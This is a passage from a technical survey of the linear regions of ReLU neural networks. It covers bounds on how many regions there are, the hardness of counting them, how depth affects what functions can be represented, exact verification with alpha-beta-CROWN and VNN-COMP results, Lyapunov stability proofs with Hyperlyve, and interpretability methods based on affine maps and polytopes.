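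The function in this example has to be steep, because any function that goes from 0 to 1 or back 1,024 times within an interval of length 1 must have a slope of at least 1,024 somewhere. A function can have many pieces without being steep, but only if most of its rises and falls are small.

The construction of Montúfar and colleagues does the same with d inputs. It divides the m units of each layer into d groups, and each group folds one coordinate into m/d stretches. One layer therefore folds (m/d)^d boxes onto a single box, and the last layer cuts that box with m hyperplanes. For l hidden layers of width m, the number of pieces is at least of the order of

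(m/d)^((l - 1)d) × m^d,

a bound that *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) also presents. With one input and width 2 it gives 2^l, which is the tent map's count. It grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. This is a worst-case result, because it shows that some weights produce this many pieces, not that training finds them.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

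Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random. Their argument is simplest with one input, where a new region starts wherever the signal entering some unit crosses that unit's threshold. If the threshold is random, the expected number of crossings is limited by how much the signal rises and falls in total. If the signal's slope is moderate, each unit therefore adds only a few crossings per unit length of input on average, however deep in the network it is.

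For d inputs and N hidden units, with N at least d, they prove that in any sufficiently large cube

(expected number of regions) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (T N)^d / d!,

where T is now a constant, not the tent map. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The network is feed-forward with one output, and no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutions.
- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases once the weights are fixed.
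- Given all the other parameters, the density of any k biases is at most C_bias^k.
- For every unit, input and positive whole number p, the average of the gradient's length to the power p is at most C_grad^p.

T depends on C_bias and C_grad. Depth does not appear in the formula, but it can increase T through C_grad if gradients grow from layer to layer. With a standard random initialisation, C_grad stays bounded as long as the network is wide compared with its depth. Nothing guarantees that it stays bounded during training.

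The tent map escapes the bound because its slope doubles at every layer and each layer's threshold is 1/2, the middle of its input range. A layer with a threshold above 1 would not fold its input at all. Random biases rarely place thresholds within the range of earlier layers' oscillations unless those oscillations are very large.

Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that the total number of regions over the whole input space should be about N^d / d!, with no constant T, which is roughly the number for a single layer of N units. To test this, they trained networks to classify MNIST digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, compared with 2^60 conceivable patterns.

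Gaines and Bi's experiments allow a second check. They trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region. The table compares their average counts for layers of width 16 with the exact formula for one layer containing the same total number of units:

| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Formula, 2 inputs | Counted, 2 inputs | Formula, 4 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs |
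|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 | 137 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 529 | 541 | 41,449 | 42,243 |
| 3 | 48 | 1,177 | 1,141 | 213,053 | 223,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,081 | 2,128 | 679,121 | 624,000 |

Stacking the units in layers made almost no difference to the number of regions, except in very narrow networks, which had fewer regions than the formula gives. Four layers of width 4 on four inputs had 448 regions on average, while one layer of 16 units has 2,517.

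However, four of the six average counts for deeper networks in the table exceed the one-layer value by about 2 to 5 per cent, so that value is not a strict upper bound.

### Neighbours and paths

Two regions are neighbours if they share a face of dimension d - 1. In a network with N hidden units, a region can have up to N neighbours. Gaines and Bi prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the average number of neighbours is at most 2d, whatever the width and depth. A cube in a regular grid also has 2d neighbours.

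The proof removes one last-layer unit at a time. Let F be the number of faces and R the number of regions. Every face separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R, and it is enough to show that F ≤ dR. Suppose this holds before a unit is added. If the existing boundaries cut the new unit's boundary into p parts, the number of regions rises by p. The number of faces rises by p for the new parts, plus one for every old face that the new boundary cuts in two. These cuts are where the p parts meet. The new boundary has dimension d - 1, so the same result in that dimension shows that there are at most (d - 1)p cuts. The number of faces therefore rises by at most dp, and F ≤ dR still holds.

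Three lines in a plane make 7 regions and 9 edges, so a region has 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours on average. Adding the ring raises this to 42/13, or about 3.2, still under the limit of 4. In the trained networks with four inputs and width 16, the average was 7.32 with one hidden layer and 7.85 with four, just below the limit of 8.

Gaines and Bi also bound the number of faces on the shortest path between any two regions by (m + 1)^l, for l hidden layers of width at most m. The bound holds because a straight line from one region to the other crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so that layer divides the line into at most m + 1 intervals. Within each interval the second-layer boundaries are flat, so they divide it into at most m + 1 shorter intervals, and the same applies to each later layer. The bound doesn't depend on the input dimension, even though the number of regions grows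 rapidly with it.

Measured paths were much shorter than the bound. With four inputs and four layers of width 16, the longest shortest path crossed about 76 faces, against a bound of 83,521. The figure was about 81 with two inputs and about 71 with five. These figures are midpoints between computed upper and lower limits. They are probably too high, because the same method gave 22.5 for a single layer of width 16, where the true value is at most 16 because a straight line can cross each of the 16 hyperplanes only once.

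The path length can exceed the number of units whose states differ between two regions, because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. Some methods measure how far apart two inputs are by counting the units that differ, but Gaines and Bi recommend using path length instead.

Gaines and Bi then studied networks trained on California house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Regions containing training points tended to have more neighbours than 2d, the limit for the average over all regions, but the cause was not established. For the two image datasets, they analysed only the last few layers, with 5 and 10 inputs, because the full networks were too large. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices, they stopped the search after 8 million regions. The evidence about regions containing data therefore comes only from small networks or small parts of networks.

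### How hard is it to count the regions?

The one-layer formula assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position. Without that assumption, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Stargalla and colleagues proved this in 2025 for all six definitions of a region. Their proof uses hyperplanes that all pass through the origin, which can encode difficult counting problems about graphs.

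An efficient algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one affine piece. It groups the units that share a hyperplane and checks whether their kinks cancel. With two hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm exists for all networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B", that must all hold, and the inputs 1 and 0 stand for true and false. For each clause, a ReLU unit computes

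relu(1 - number of true terms in the clause),

which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Other first-layer units build a function g that is 0 when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else. The output is

relu(g + ε - sum of the clause units),

with ε a small positive number. This output is positive only close to assignments that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the network is zero everywhere and has a single piece. Otherwise it has more than one. An efficient way to detect a second piece would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

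With three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the number of pieces to within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1. The hardness results for two or more hidden layers apply to the four definitions of a piece that depend only on the function, not to activation regions. For activation regions, deciding whether there is more than one is trivial, because any nonzero weight in the first layer creates at least two.

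The construction also shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function. These are all worst-case results about specially built networks, but algorithms can still list the regions of small trained networks, as in Gaines and Bi's experiments.

### Which functions can a given depth represent?

Theorems from the late 1980s show that one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired. Representing a piecewise affine function exactly is harder. With one hidden layer, the kinks run along complete hyperplanes. The function max(0, x1, x2) has kinks along three rays that meet at the origin, so one hidden layer cannot compute it.

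The general limit of ⌈log2(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers goes back to Raman Arora and colleagues in 2018. It relies on the fact that any continuous piecewise affine function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers:

max(a, b) = relu(a) - relu(-a) + relu(b - a).

A ReLU network can find the maximum of d + 1 numbers by keeping the larger of each pair, which halves the number of candidates at each layer. Christoph Hertrich and colleagues later conjectured that no shallower network could compute this maximum.

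*Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck et al., 2025) disproved the conjecture by showing that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers, for which the tournament needs three. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß et al., July 2026) used a computer search to extend this to twelve numbers. Three months later, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich et al., 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise affine function, with any number of inputs.

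Brunck and colleagues' proof translates functions into shapes. The maximum of several linear functions corresponds to the convex shape whose corners are their coefficient vectors, and the maximum of n separate numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. One hidden layer can build parallelepipeds (slanted boxes), and a second can join a box to a point to make a pyramid. They then add and subtract pyramids to obtain a simplex plus some lower-dimensional remainders, which they handle by induction.

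The result depends on which weights are allowed. Earlier work by Haase, Hertrich and Loho shows that the tournament's depth is optimal for whole-number weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that when the weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least ⌈log3 n⌉ hidden layers. Computers normally store weights as such fractions, so a network stored this way with two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, though it can come very close.

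A shallow network may also need to be very wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network with two hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers, found with AI coding agents and checked in the proof assistant Lean. For three numbers, the layers have 7 and 5 units. For ten, they have 56 and about 1.25 trillion, whereas a tournament of pairwise maxima needs at most 45 units over four hidden layers. A narrower network with two hidden layers may exist.

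Some other functions provably need exponential width. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) constructs one such function of d inputs. A network with three hidden layers can compute it with polynomial width, but a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d-1)/d units in the first, which is about 18 million for 30 inputs. The function takes values between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2√d.

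Safran also proves that an extra layer can help at every depth, even if the network need only approximate the function. For every h ≥ 1, some function can be computed with h + 1 hidden layers of width at most a constant times d^4, while any network with h hidden layers and width at most 2^d / (2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. The proof places 2^d small copies of a simpler hard function so that no hyperplane can touch more than d of them. A first layer with w units is then affine on all but at most wd copies. On those where it is affine, it can be merged into the next layer, giving a network with one fewer layer. Repeating the argument eventually leaves an affine map, which cannot fit the original hard function.

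The copies have to be exponentially small, so the combined function is exponentially steep. Safran stretches the input space to bring the Lipschitz constant down to 1, which moves all the test inputs exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling can move the exponential factor between slope and distance but cannot remove it. By contrast, Safran cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues that when inputs are spread evenly over the cube from -1 to 1 in each coordinate, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate, to any fixed accuracy, any function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as d grows.

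## What can be proved exactly because the pieces are affine?

On a bounded polyhedron, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at vertices (corners). Through any point that is not a vertex, some straight line stays inside the polyhedron for a while in both directions. Along that line the function either stays constant or rises one way, so we can move in a direction where it does not fall until we hit a face, then repeat the process within that face. We end at a vertex where the value is at least as high as at the starting point.

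A ReLU network is affine on each activation region, so checking finitely many vertices can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs. For example, the three-unit network relu(relu(x1) + relu(x2) - 1) has seven regions on the square where both inputs range from -1 to 2, and these regions have 13 different vertices. The output is 0 at eight of them, 1 at four and 3 at (2, 2), so it lies between 0 and 3 everywhere in the square.

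Statements about classifiers have the same form. We can prove that a network scores "cat" above "dog" for every image in a set by showing that the smallest value of the cat score minus the dog score is positive. This difference is also affine on each region. With many inputs there are too many vertices to list (a cube in 3,072 dimensions has 2^3072), but linear programming, which maximises an affine function subject to linear inequalities, can find the extremes without listing them. Linear programs can be solved efficiently, so the hard part is the number of regions.

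### Listing the regions

Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, list every region inside a bounded polyhedron, one layer at a time:

1. For each unit in the layer, a linear program checks whether the unit's boundary crosses the polyhedron. If it doesn't, the unit is always on or always off there and can be ignored.
2. The algorithm picks a point and records which of the remaining units are on. Their inequalities define the first subregion.
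3. It reverses one of these inequalities to step across a face. Another linear program looks for the largest ball that fits on the other side. If no ball fits, there is no full-dimensional region there.
4. It repeats step 3 from every new subregion until it finds no more neighbours.
5. Inside each subregion the next layer's inputs are affine functions of x, so the algorithm multiplies out the weights and starts again with that layer.

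In the three-unit network, the first layer cuts the square into four parts. The last unit is off wherever a and b are both off, but it cuts each of the other three parts in two, which gives the seven regions.

Step 4 cannot miss a subregion, because any two subregions of the same parent region are connected by a chain in which each subregion shares a face with the next. A straight line between the two stays inside the parent because the parent is convex. Moving one end of the line slightly makes it cross the units' boundaries one at a time, so the subregions it passes through form such a chain.

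The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the boundaries of m units cross a region in d dimensions, the algorithm may have to solve on the order of m(m + 1)^d linear programs for that region alone. With m = 100, that is about a million for two inputs and about 10^22 for ten.

Two earlier tools avoid part of this computation by producing less. SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) finds the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. This is enough to draw the slice or prove something about it, but not about inputs outside it. A method that Berzins published the same year works on the edges of regions. The network is affine along each edge, so a new unit's values at the two ends determine whether and where it switches, and the method cuts the edge there. Graphics processors can do this for many edges at once. However, the method returns vertices, and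 some proofs also need the inequalities that define each region.

### Encoding the switches as whole numbers

An optimisation solver can search the regions without listing them all. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The equation y = relu(z) is then equivalent to

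y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z - l(1 - δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z means that z cannot be positive. The variable δ therefore indicates whether the unit is on or off, and units that cannot change state on the input set don't need one.

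The affine layers are already linear equations, so the network becomes a list of linear constraints. Fixing every δ selects one activation pattern and leaves a linear program over that pattern's region. To check the cat classifier, the solver maximises the dog score minus the cat score. If the maximum is negative, the cat score is proved to be higher for every input being checked. Otherwise, the maximising input is a counterexample.

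Solvers usually begin by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the inequalities then gives

y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l),

which is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Each pair (z, y) can now lie anywhere in a triangle instead of exactly on the bent graph of the ReLU. The relaxed maximum is at least the true one, so it still gives a valid upper bound. If that bound is too high, the solver picks a switch, tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and discards any branch whose bound is already low enough.

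Narrower limits l and u make the triangles smaller, so it helps to compute narrow limits first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for smaller networks, the winning program, alpha-beta-CROWN, does this and then uses a mixed-integer formulation from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019).

### Bounding and branching

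For larger networks, alpha-beta-CROWN replaces the general solver with a faster way of computing bounds. The simplest such method passes intervals through the network. For example, relu(x) + relu(-x) equals |x|, so its maximum for x between -1 and 1 is 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on the sum is 2. This bound is loose because each unit's interval is computed separately, although the two units are never on together. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 fixes this, because one unit is off in each half, so the bound on each half is 1.

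Linear bounds lose less information because they keep x in the formula. On the same interval, relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(-x) ≤ (1 - x)/2. The right-hand sides sum to exactly 1, without any splitting.

But linear bounds can be loose too. Consider

g(x) = relu(x) - 2relu(x - 1/2)

for x between -1 and 1. It rises from 0 to a peak of 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0. An upper bound on g needs a lower bound on the second ReLU, and relu(z) ≥ αz holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

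g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 - 2α(x - 1/2).

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 for α = 0 and 3 for α = 1. The best choice is α = 1/4, where the x terms cancel and leave 3/4. No other α gives a smaller maximum, because at x = 1/2 the right-hand side is 3/4 for every α.

A proof that g never exceeds 0.6 therefore needs branching. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, so the second unit is also off and g is 0. If the first unit is on, relu(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 1/2 for the second unit gives g ≤ x - (x - 1/2) = 1/2. Together, the two branches prove that the maximum of g is exactly 1/2.

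The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to these adjustable slopes, which the program improves by gradient ascent. The "beta" refers to multipliers that bring each branch's extra condition, such as "this unit is on", into the bound. The program runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

If the bounds never become tight enough, branching continues until every unit's state is fixed. The network is then affine, so a linear program can settle the branch exactly. A network with k undecided units could need 2^k branches, although most searches stop much earlier. With a curved activation such as tanh, the function is still curved after a unit's sign is fixed, so the verifier has to keep splitting the unit's range into smaller intervals.

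### Proving that a system is stable

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use region listing to prove that physical systems settle down. Let x be the state of a system, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm, and let f(x) be the rate at which the state changes. The system rests at the origin, so f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves.

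For example, the two-unit network V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for the one-dimensional system in which x changes at the rate -x³. For positive x, the slope of V is 1, so V changes at the rate -x³, which is negative. For negative x, the slope is -1, so V changes at the rate x³, which is also negative. The system therefore approaches zero from any starting point.

Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network to be V, lists the network's regions in a bounded domain, and checks each region separately. V is affine on each region, so checking its values at the vertices proves that it is positive. For the same reason, V can have a unique minimum at the origin only if the origin is a vertex. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero, so that all of that layer's boundaries pass through the origin.

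Hyperlyve checks that V decreases on each region, where the gradient of V is a constant vector g. V therefore changes at the rate g·f(x), in which only f is nonlinear. Hyperlyve encloses the region in a box, computes an affine upper bound on g·f(x) over that box, and maximises the bound over the region with a linear program. If the maximum is not negative, it halves the box and tries again. Earlier region-based methods replaced f with a piecewise affine approximation, whereas this procedure proves that V decreases under f itself. The controller inside f can be a tanh network, because only V has to be piecewise affine.

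When a check fails, Hyperlyve adds the states where it failed to the training data and trains V again. In an early attempt on the Lorenz system, a three-dimensional model from the study of weather, it found 221 such states in about 12 seconds.

Yarbrough and colleagues argue that checking the interiors of the regions is enough. The rate could be zero on a boundary, and the system might circle there forever at constant height. They argue that this cannot happen because such a path would have corners, which smooth dynamics cannot follow. This reasoning fails in four or more dimensions, where a boundary can contain a flat two-dimensional patch of constant height that a smooth circle fits inside. The program's check is stricter than the theorem because a linear program includes the faces of each region, so a negative maximum rules out a zero rate there too.

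A certificate has two other limits. First, the rate is zero at the origin, so Hyperlyve leaves out a box reaching 10^-6 from it in each coordinate and proves nothing about motion inside. Three competing methods have exclusions ranging from about 10^-4 to 0.1. Second, the system can leave the domain even if V decreases throughout it. In one test system, x1 changes at the rate -x1 + x1x2, and the domain allows x1 up to 100 and x2 up to 10. At the state (100, 5), x1 is growing at a rate of 400, so the system leaves the domain at once. The guarantee covers starting points in a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the domain.

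The paper also proves that checking either condition is co-NP-complete. One bad state is enough to refute a candidate V and is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always confirm that no bad state exists. Positivity is easy to check once the vertices are known, so the hard part is finding the regions. The decrease condition can be hard to check even within one region. If the gradient of V is (1, ..., 1), V changes at a rate equal to the sum of the components of f, which can be any quadratic function. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more on a polyhedron.

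Hyperlyve's speed comes mostly from its listing method. The subregions of different parent regions don't affect one another, so separate processor cores can explore them. It also steps across a region's actual faces instead of testing every unit, and a typical region has far fewer faces than a large network has units. The table compares it with Relucent, the tool by Gaines and Bi, and Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), by Vincent and Schwager:

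| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | Hyperlyve | Relucent | RPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (simulated spacecraft) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s | 36.5 s | 3.8 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 1,212.3 s | 350.2 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 77.6 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

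The headline speed-up of over 150 times is relative to Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is about 44 times, and on three small networks one of the other tools was faster.

The stability proofs used smaller networks. For a model of an epidemic spreading between ten places, V had ten inputs, 24 hidden units and 107 regions, and the whole process took 77 seconds. FOSSIL, an earlier tool, reached the one-hour limit on the versions with eight, nine and ten places, though it was faster than Hyperlyve with three or four. A robot arm with two joints, four state variables and a neural controller needed 3,010 regions and 53 minutes.

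Yarbrough and colleagues also used alpha-beta-CROWN to check finished Lyapunov functions without listing regions. On the epidemic models with seven to ten places, alpha-beta-CROWN ran for an hour without reaching an answer, while Hyperlyve took just over three seconds. Listing the regions first is worthwhile when V has few regions and the dynamics are complicated.

### Where exact methods stop

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) sharpens this result. Listing all the regions of a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n units takes on the order of n^(Ld) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the exponent has to grow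 in proportion to d at fixed depth and to L for a fixed number of inputs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the satisfiability problem for logical formulas takes exponential time. Even with a single input, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's output is ever positive if its depth can grow.

These theorems leave room for success on particular networks, and an annual competition measures how much. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, and eleven took part in 2026. Each question gives a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. In the main track of 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came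 second with 3,108 answers. Ladner and colleagues give these results for alpha-beta-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
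| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, because a small enough change to an image leaves most units in the same state, even in a huge network, and only the undecided units need branching. Difficulty also depends on which questions are chosen. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed images that a simple bound could already settle.

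A fuller test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a convolutional network that its developers had trained to be easy to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that 66% of the images keep their correct label when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. After 1,000 seconds per image, it left 6.6% of the images undecided for this network and 14.3% for a wider version.

NP-completeness doesn't make every instance hard in practice. One benchmark has 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved all of them.

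The proofs are exact for ideal arithmetic, but computers round numbers and verification programs have bugs. The competition's organisers rerun each claimed counterexample through the network on a reference system. They can check a claimed proof only when another program finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than the winner, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the questions with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose false proofs. A long-term goal of the competition is to require every program to output a proof that others can check.

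## Do the pieces explain how a network works?

Verification proves what a network's output will be, but people often want to know why the network gave that output. Inside an activation region the answer seems complete, because the output is a constant plus each input times a fixed coefficient. For example, at the input (1.5, 0.5) the three-unit network computes x1 + x2 - 1 = 1. The first input contributes 1.5, the second 0.5 and the constant -1, and these add up to the whole output.

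### Reading the affine map

Chu and colleagues turned this into a method called OpenBox. It runs every training example through the network and records the activation pattern. When a new pattern appears, OpenBox multiplies out the weight matrices to get the region's affine map and stores the inequalities that define the region. The coefficients of the map show how much each pixel counts towards each class, and the coefficients of the inequalities show why an image belongs to that region. OpenBox skips regions without data, so its running time grows only linearly with the number of training examples.

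Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact (they reproduce the network's output) and consistent (similar inputs get similar explanations). They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that makes altered copies of an input, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the results. The test networks had ten hidden units and distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small greyscale images.

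On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly, which follows from the algebra. LIME's predictions were inexact, and were far off for coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues measured consistency by comparing each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's coefficients were identical for about half the images, because both images were in the same region. The coefficients can change abruptly across a boundary between regions. LIME's explanations were less consistent throughout.

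They also set the highest-weighted pixels to zero, which changed the network's predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. OpenBox's coefficients therefore identify pixels that the network relies on, but people could not always make sense of them. The coefficients highlighted recognisable parts of boots and bags, such as the heel, but were "cluttered" for coats and pullovers. After Chu and colleagues retrained the network with sparse, non-negative weights, the coefficients highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy barely changed (86.7%, compared with 86.8% before).

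The retrained coat network was also nearly linear. One region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier labelled 89.4% of them correctly. That classifier would be right on at least 88.0% of all 8,000 images, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression. Most of the advantage over logistic regression therefore came from finding a better linear classifier. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can handle the rest, but setting aside 126 images contributed little.

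Later methods extend the same idea. Barua, Ahmed and Begum's Re3 (2026) computes the exact affine map for each input. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, translate a whole ReLU network into a list of regions and linear functions. If the list satisfies an extra condition, it can be converted directly into logical formulas.

### Why an exact coefficient can mislead

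A coefficient is a rate of change that holds only inside its region. At (0.4, 0.4), the three-unit network outputs 0 and both coefficients are 0, even though raising the first input to 1 makes the output 0.4. The output at (0.4, 0.4) is 0 because x1 + x2 is less than 1, and this condition appears in the region's inequalities, not in its affine map. A large network can have thousands of such inequalities for a single region.

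Coefficients can even have the wrong sign for practical purposes. Applying the tent map ten times gives a function that oscillates between 0 and 1 with slopes of 1,024 and -1,024. Dividing this function by 500 and adding x gives a new function that stays within 0.002 of x on the interval from 0 to 1, so it is almost a straight line with slope 1. Yet its exact slope is about 3.05 on half of its 1,024 pieces and about -1.05 on the other half. On the falling pieces, an exact explanation would be that increasing x lowers the output, but this is true only for changes smaller than about a thousandth.

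### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses regions to work out what a network's internal activations mean. Researchers usually interpret single hidden units, or directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Many units respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions are often easier to interpret, but a layer of n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. ReLUs can block this interference if it stays below a unit's threshold.

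Because of these thresholds, the length of an activation vector matters as well as its direction. In the three-unit network, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8) point in the same direction, but the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Biases cause this difference, because multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number never switches a unit on or off. When Black and colleagues lengthened a hidden activation vector produced by a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1's classification changed to cheetah.

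They therefore treat a hidden layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network and divide them into activation regions, which they call polytopes. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one unit, so their affine maps are similar unless that unit has large weights. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. They made three predictions:

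- Groups of regions have a single meaning, even where a direction has several.
- Region boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings.
- When an activation vector is lengthened or shortened, the network's answer changes where the vector crosses many boundaries.

### What the experiments found

For the first prediction, they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model. They looked through the clusters and judged that most had a single meaning, such as one kind of animal. Clustering the activation patterns also gave meaningful groups, including decimal points in numbers and phrases about spans of time.

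This is only weak evidence for regions. Black and colleagues expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently similar activations to find clusters with a single meaning. They also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one GPT-2 layer, and most of these had a single meaning too.

They tested the second prediction on pairs of images in InceptionV1. For each pair, they counted the units whose states differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained network, this density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes (t = -14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10^-46). The untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. It grew in layers closer to the output, where activations carry more information about the class.

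The third prediction did worse. In the trained network, boundaries were densest about halfway between an activation vector and the origin. The same dense shell appeared in directions made of random noise, so it does not depend on an image's content. When Black and colleagues lengthened the vectors instead, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse.

GPT-2 uses GELU, so it does not have exact polytopes. Black and colleagues recorded only whether each unit was above or below its threshold. For a more faithful treatment, they point to Balestriero and Baraniuk's probabilistic version of the spline theory, which averages the affine maps according to how likely each one is to apply. At an input of 0.5, GELU is "on" with probability 0.69, so its output is 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.35, but its slope is about 0.87. The averaged map gives the right output but not the right slope,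 so its coefficients explain less than those of a ReLU network. LayerNorm is a further obstacle because its divisor also depends on the input.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach is worth its drawbacks. A direction that means the same thing everywhere is much easier to use than one that is valid only in some regions. They also had not found a way to use polytopes to break a network into features that people can understand separately.

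### Can regions be grouped?

The number of regions is a problem for any explanation that treats them one at a time. Sattelberg and colleagues call listing all of a network's affine maps "wildly impractical", and restricting the list to regions with data may not shorten it enough. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) records the activation patterns of 220,738 samples in the ReLU blocks of a two-layer transformer. The first block had 67,313 distinct patterns and the second had 145,834, or about 1.5 samples per pattern. An explanation of one pattern in the second block would usually apply to only one or two samples.

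Such fine regions can also make a network look as if it has learned more than it has. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures how much an input's region reveals about its class. If Y is the class, Π the region and T the activation vector at some layer, then

I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) - I(Y; Π | T),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The last term is the information lost when a layer folds different regions together. Suppose the class is the sign of x, both signs are equally likely, and the network computes |x|. The region reveals the class completely, which is 1 bit, but the output |x| reveals nothing if x and -x are equally common. The equation becomes 0 = 1 + 0 - 1.

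The region term can be estimated by counting examples, but the estimate fails when every example has its own region, because the region then identifies the example and therefore its label, even in an untrained network. To fix this, the paper merges regions whose matrices are nearly equal, ignoring the constants. It measures the difference between two matrices relative to their average size, and reports that tolerances of 0.2 to 0.5 were useful. Merging made the estimates informative again when there were only slightly too many regions for the data.

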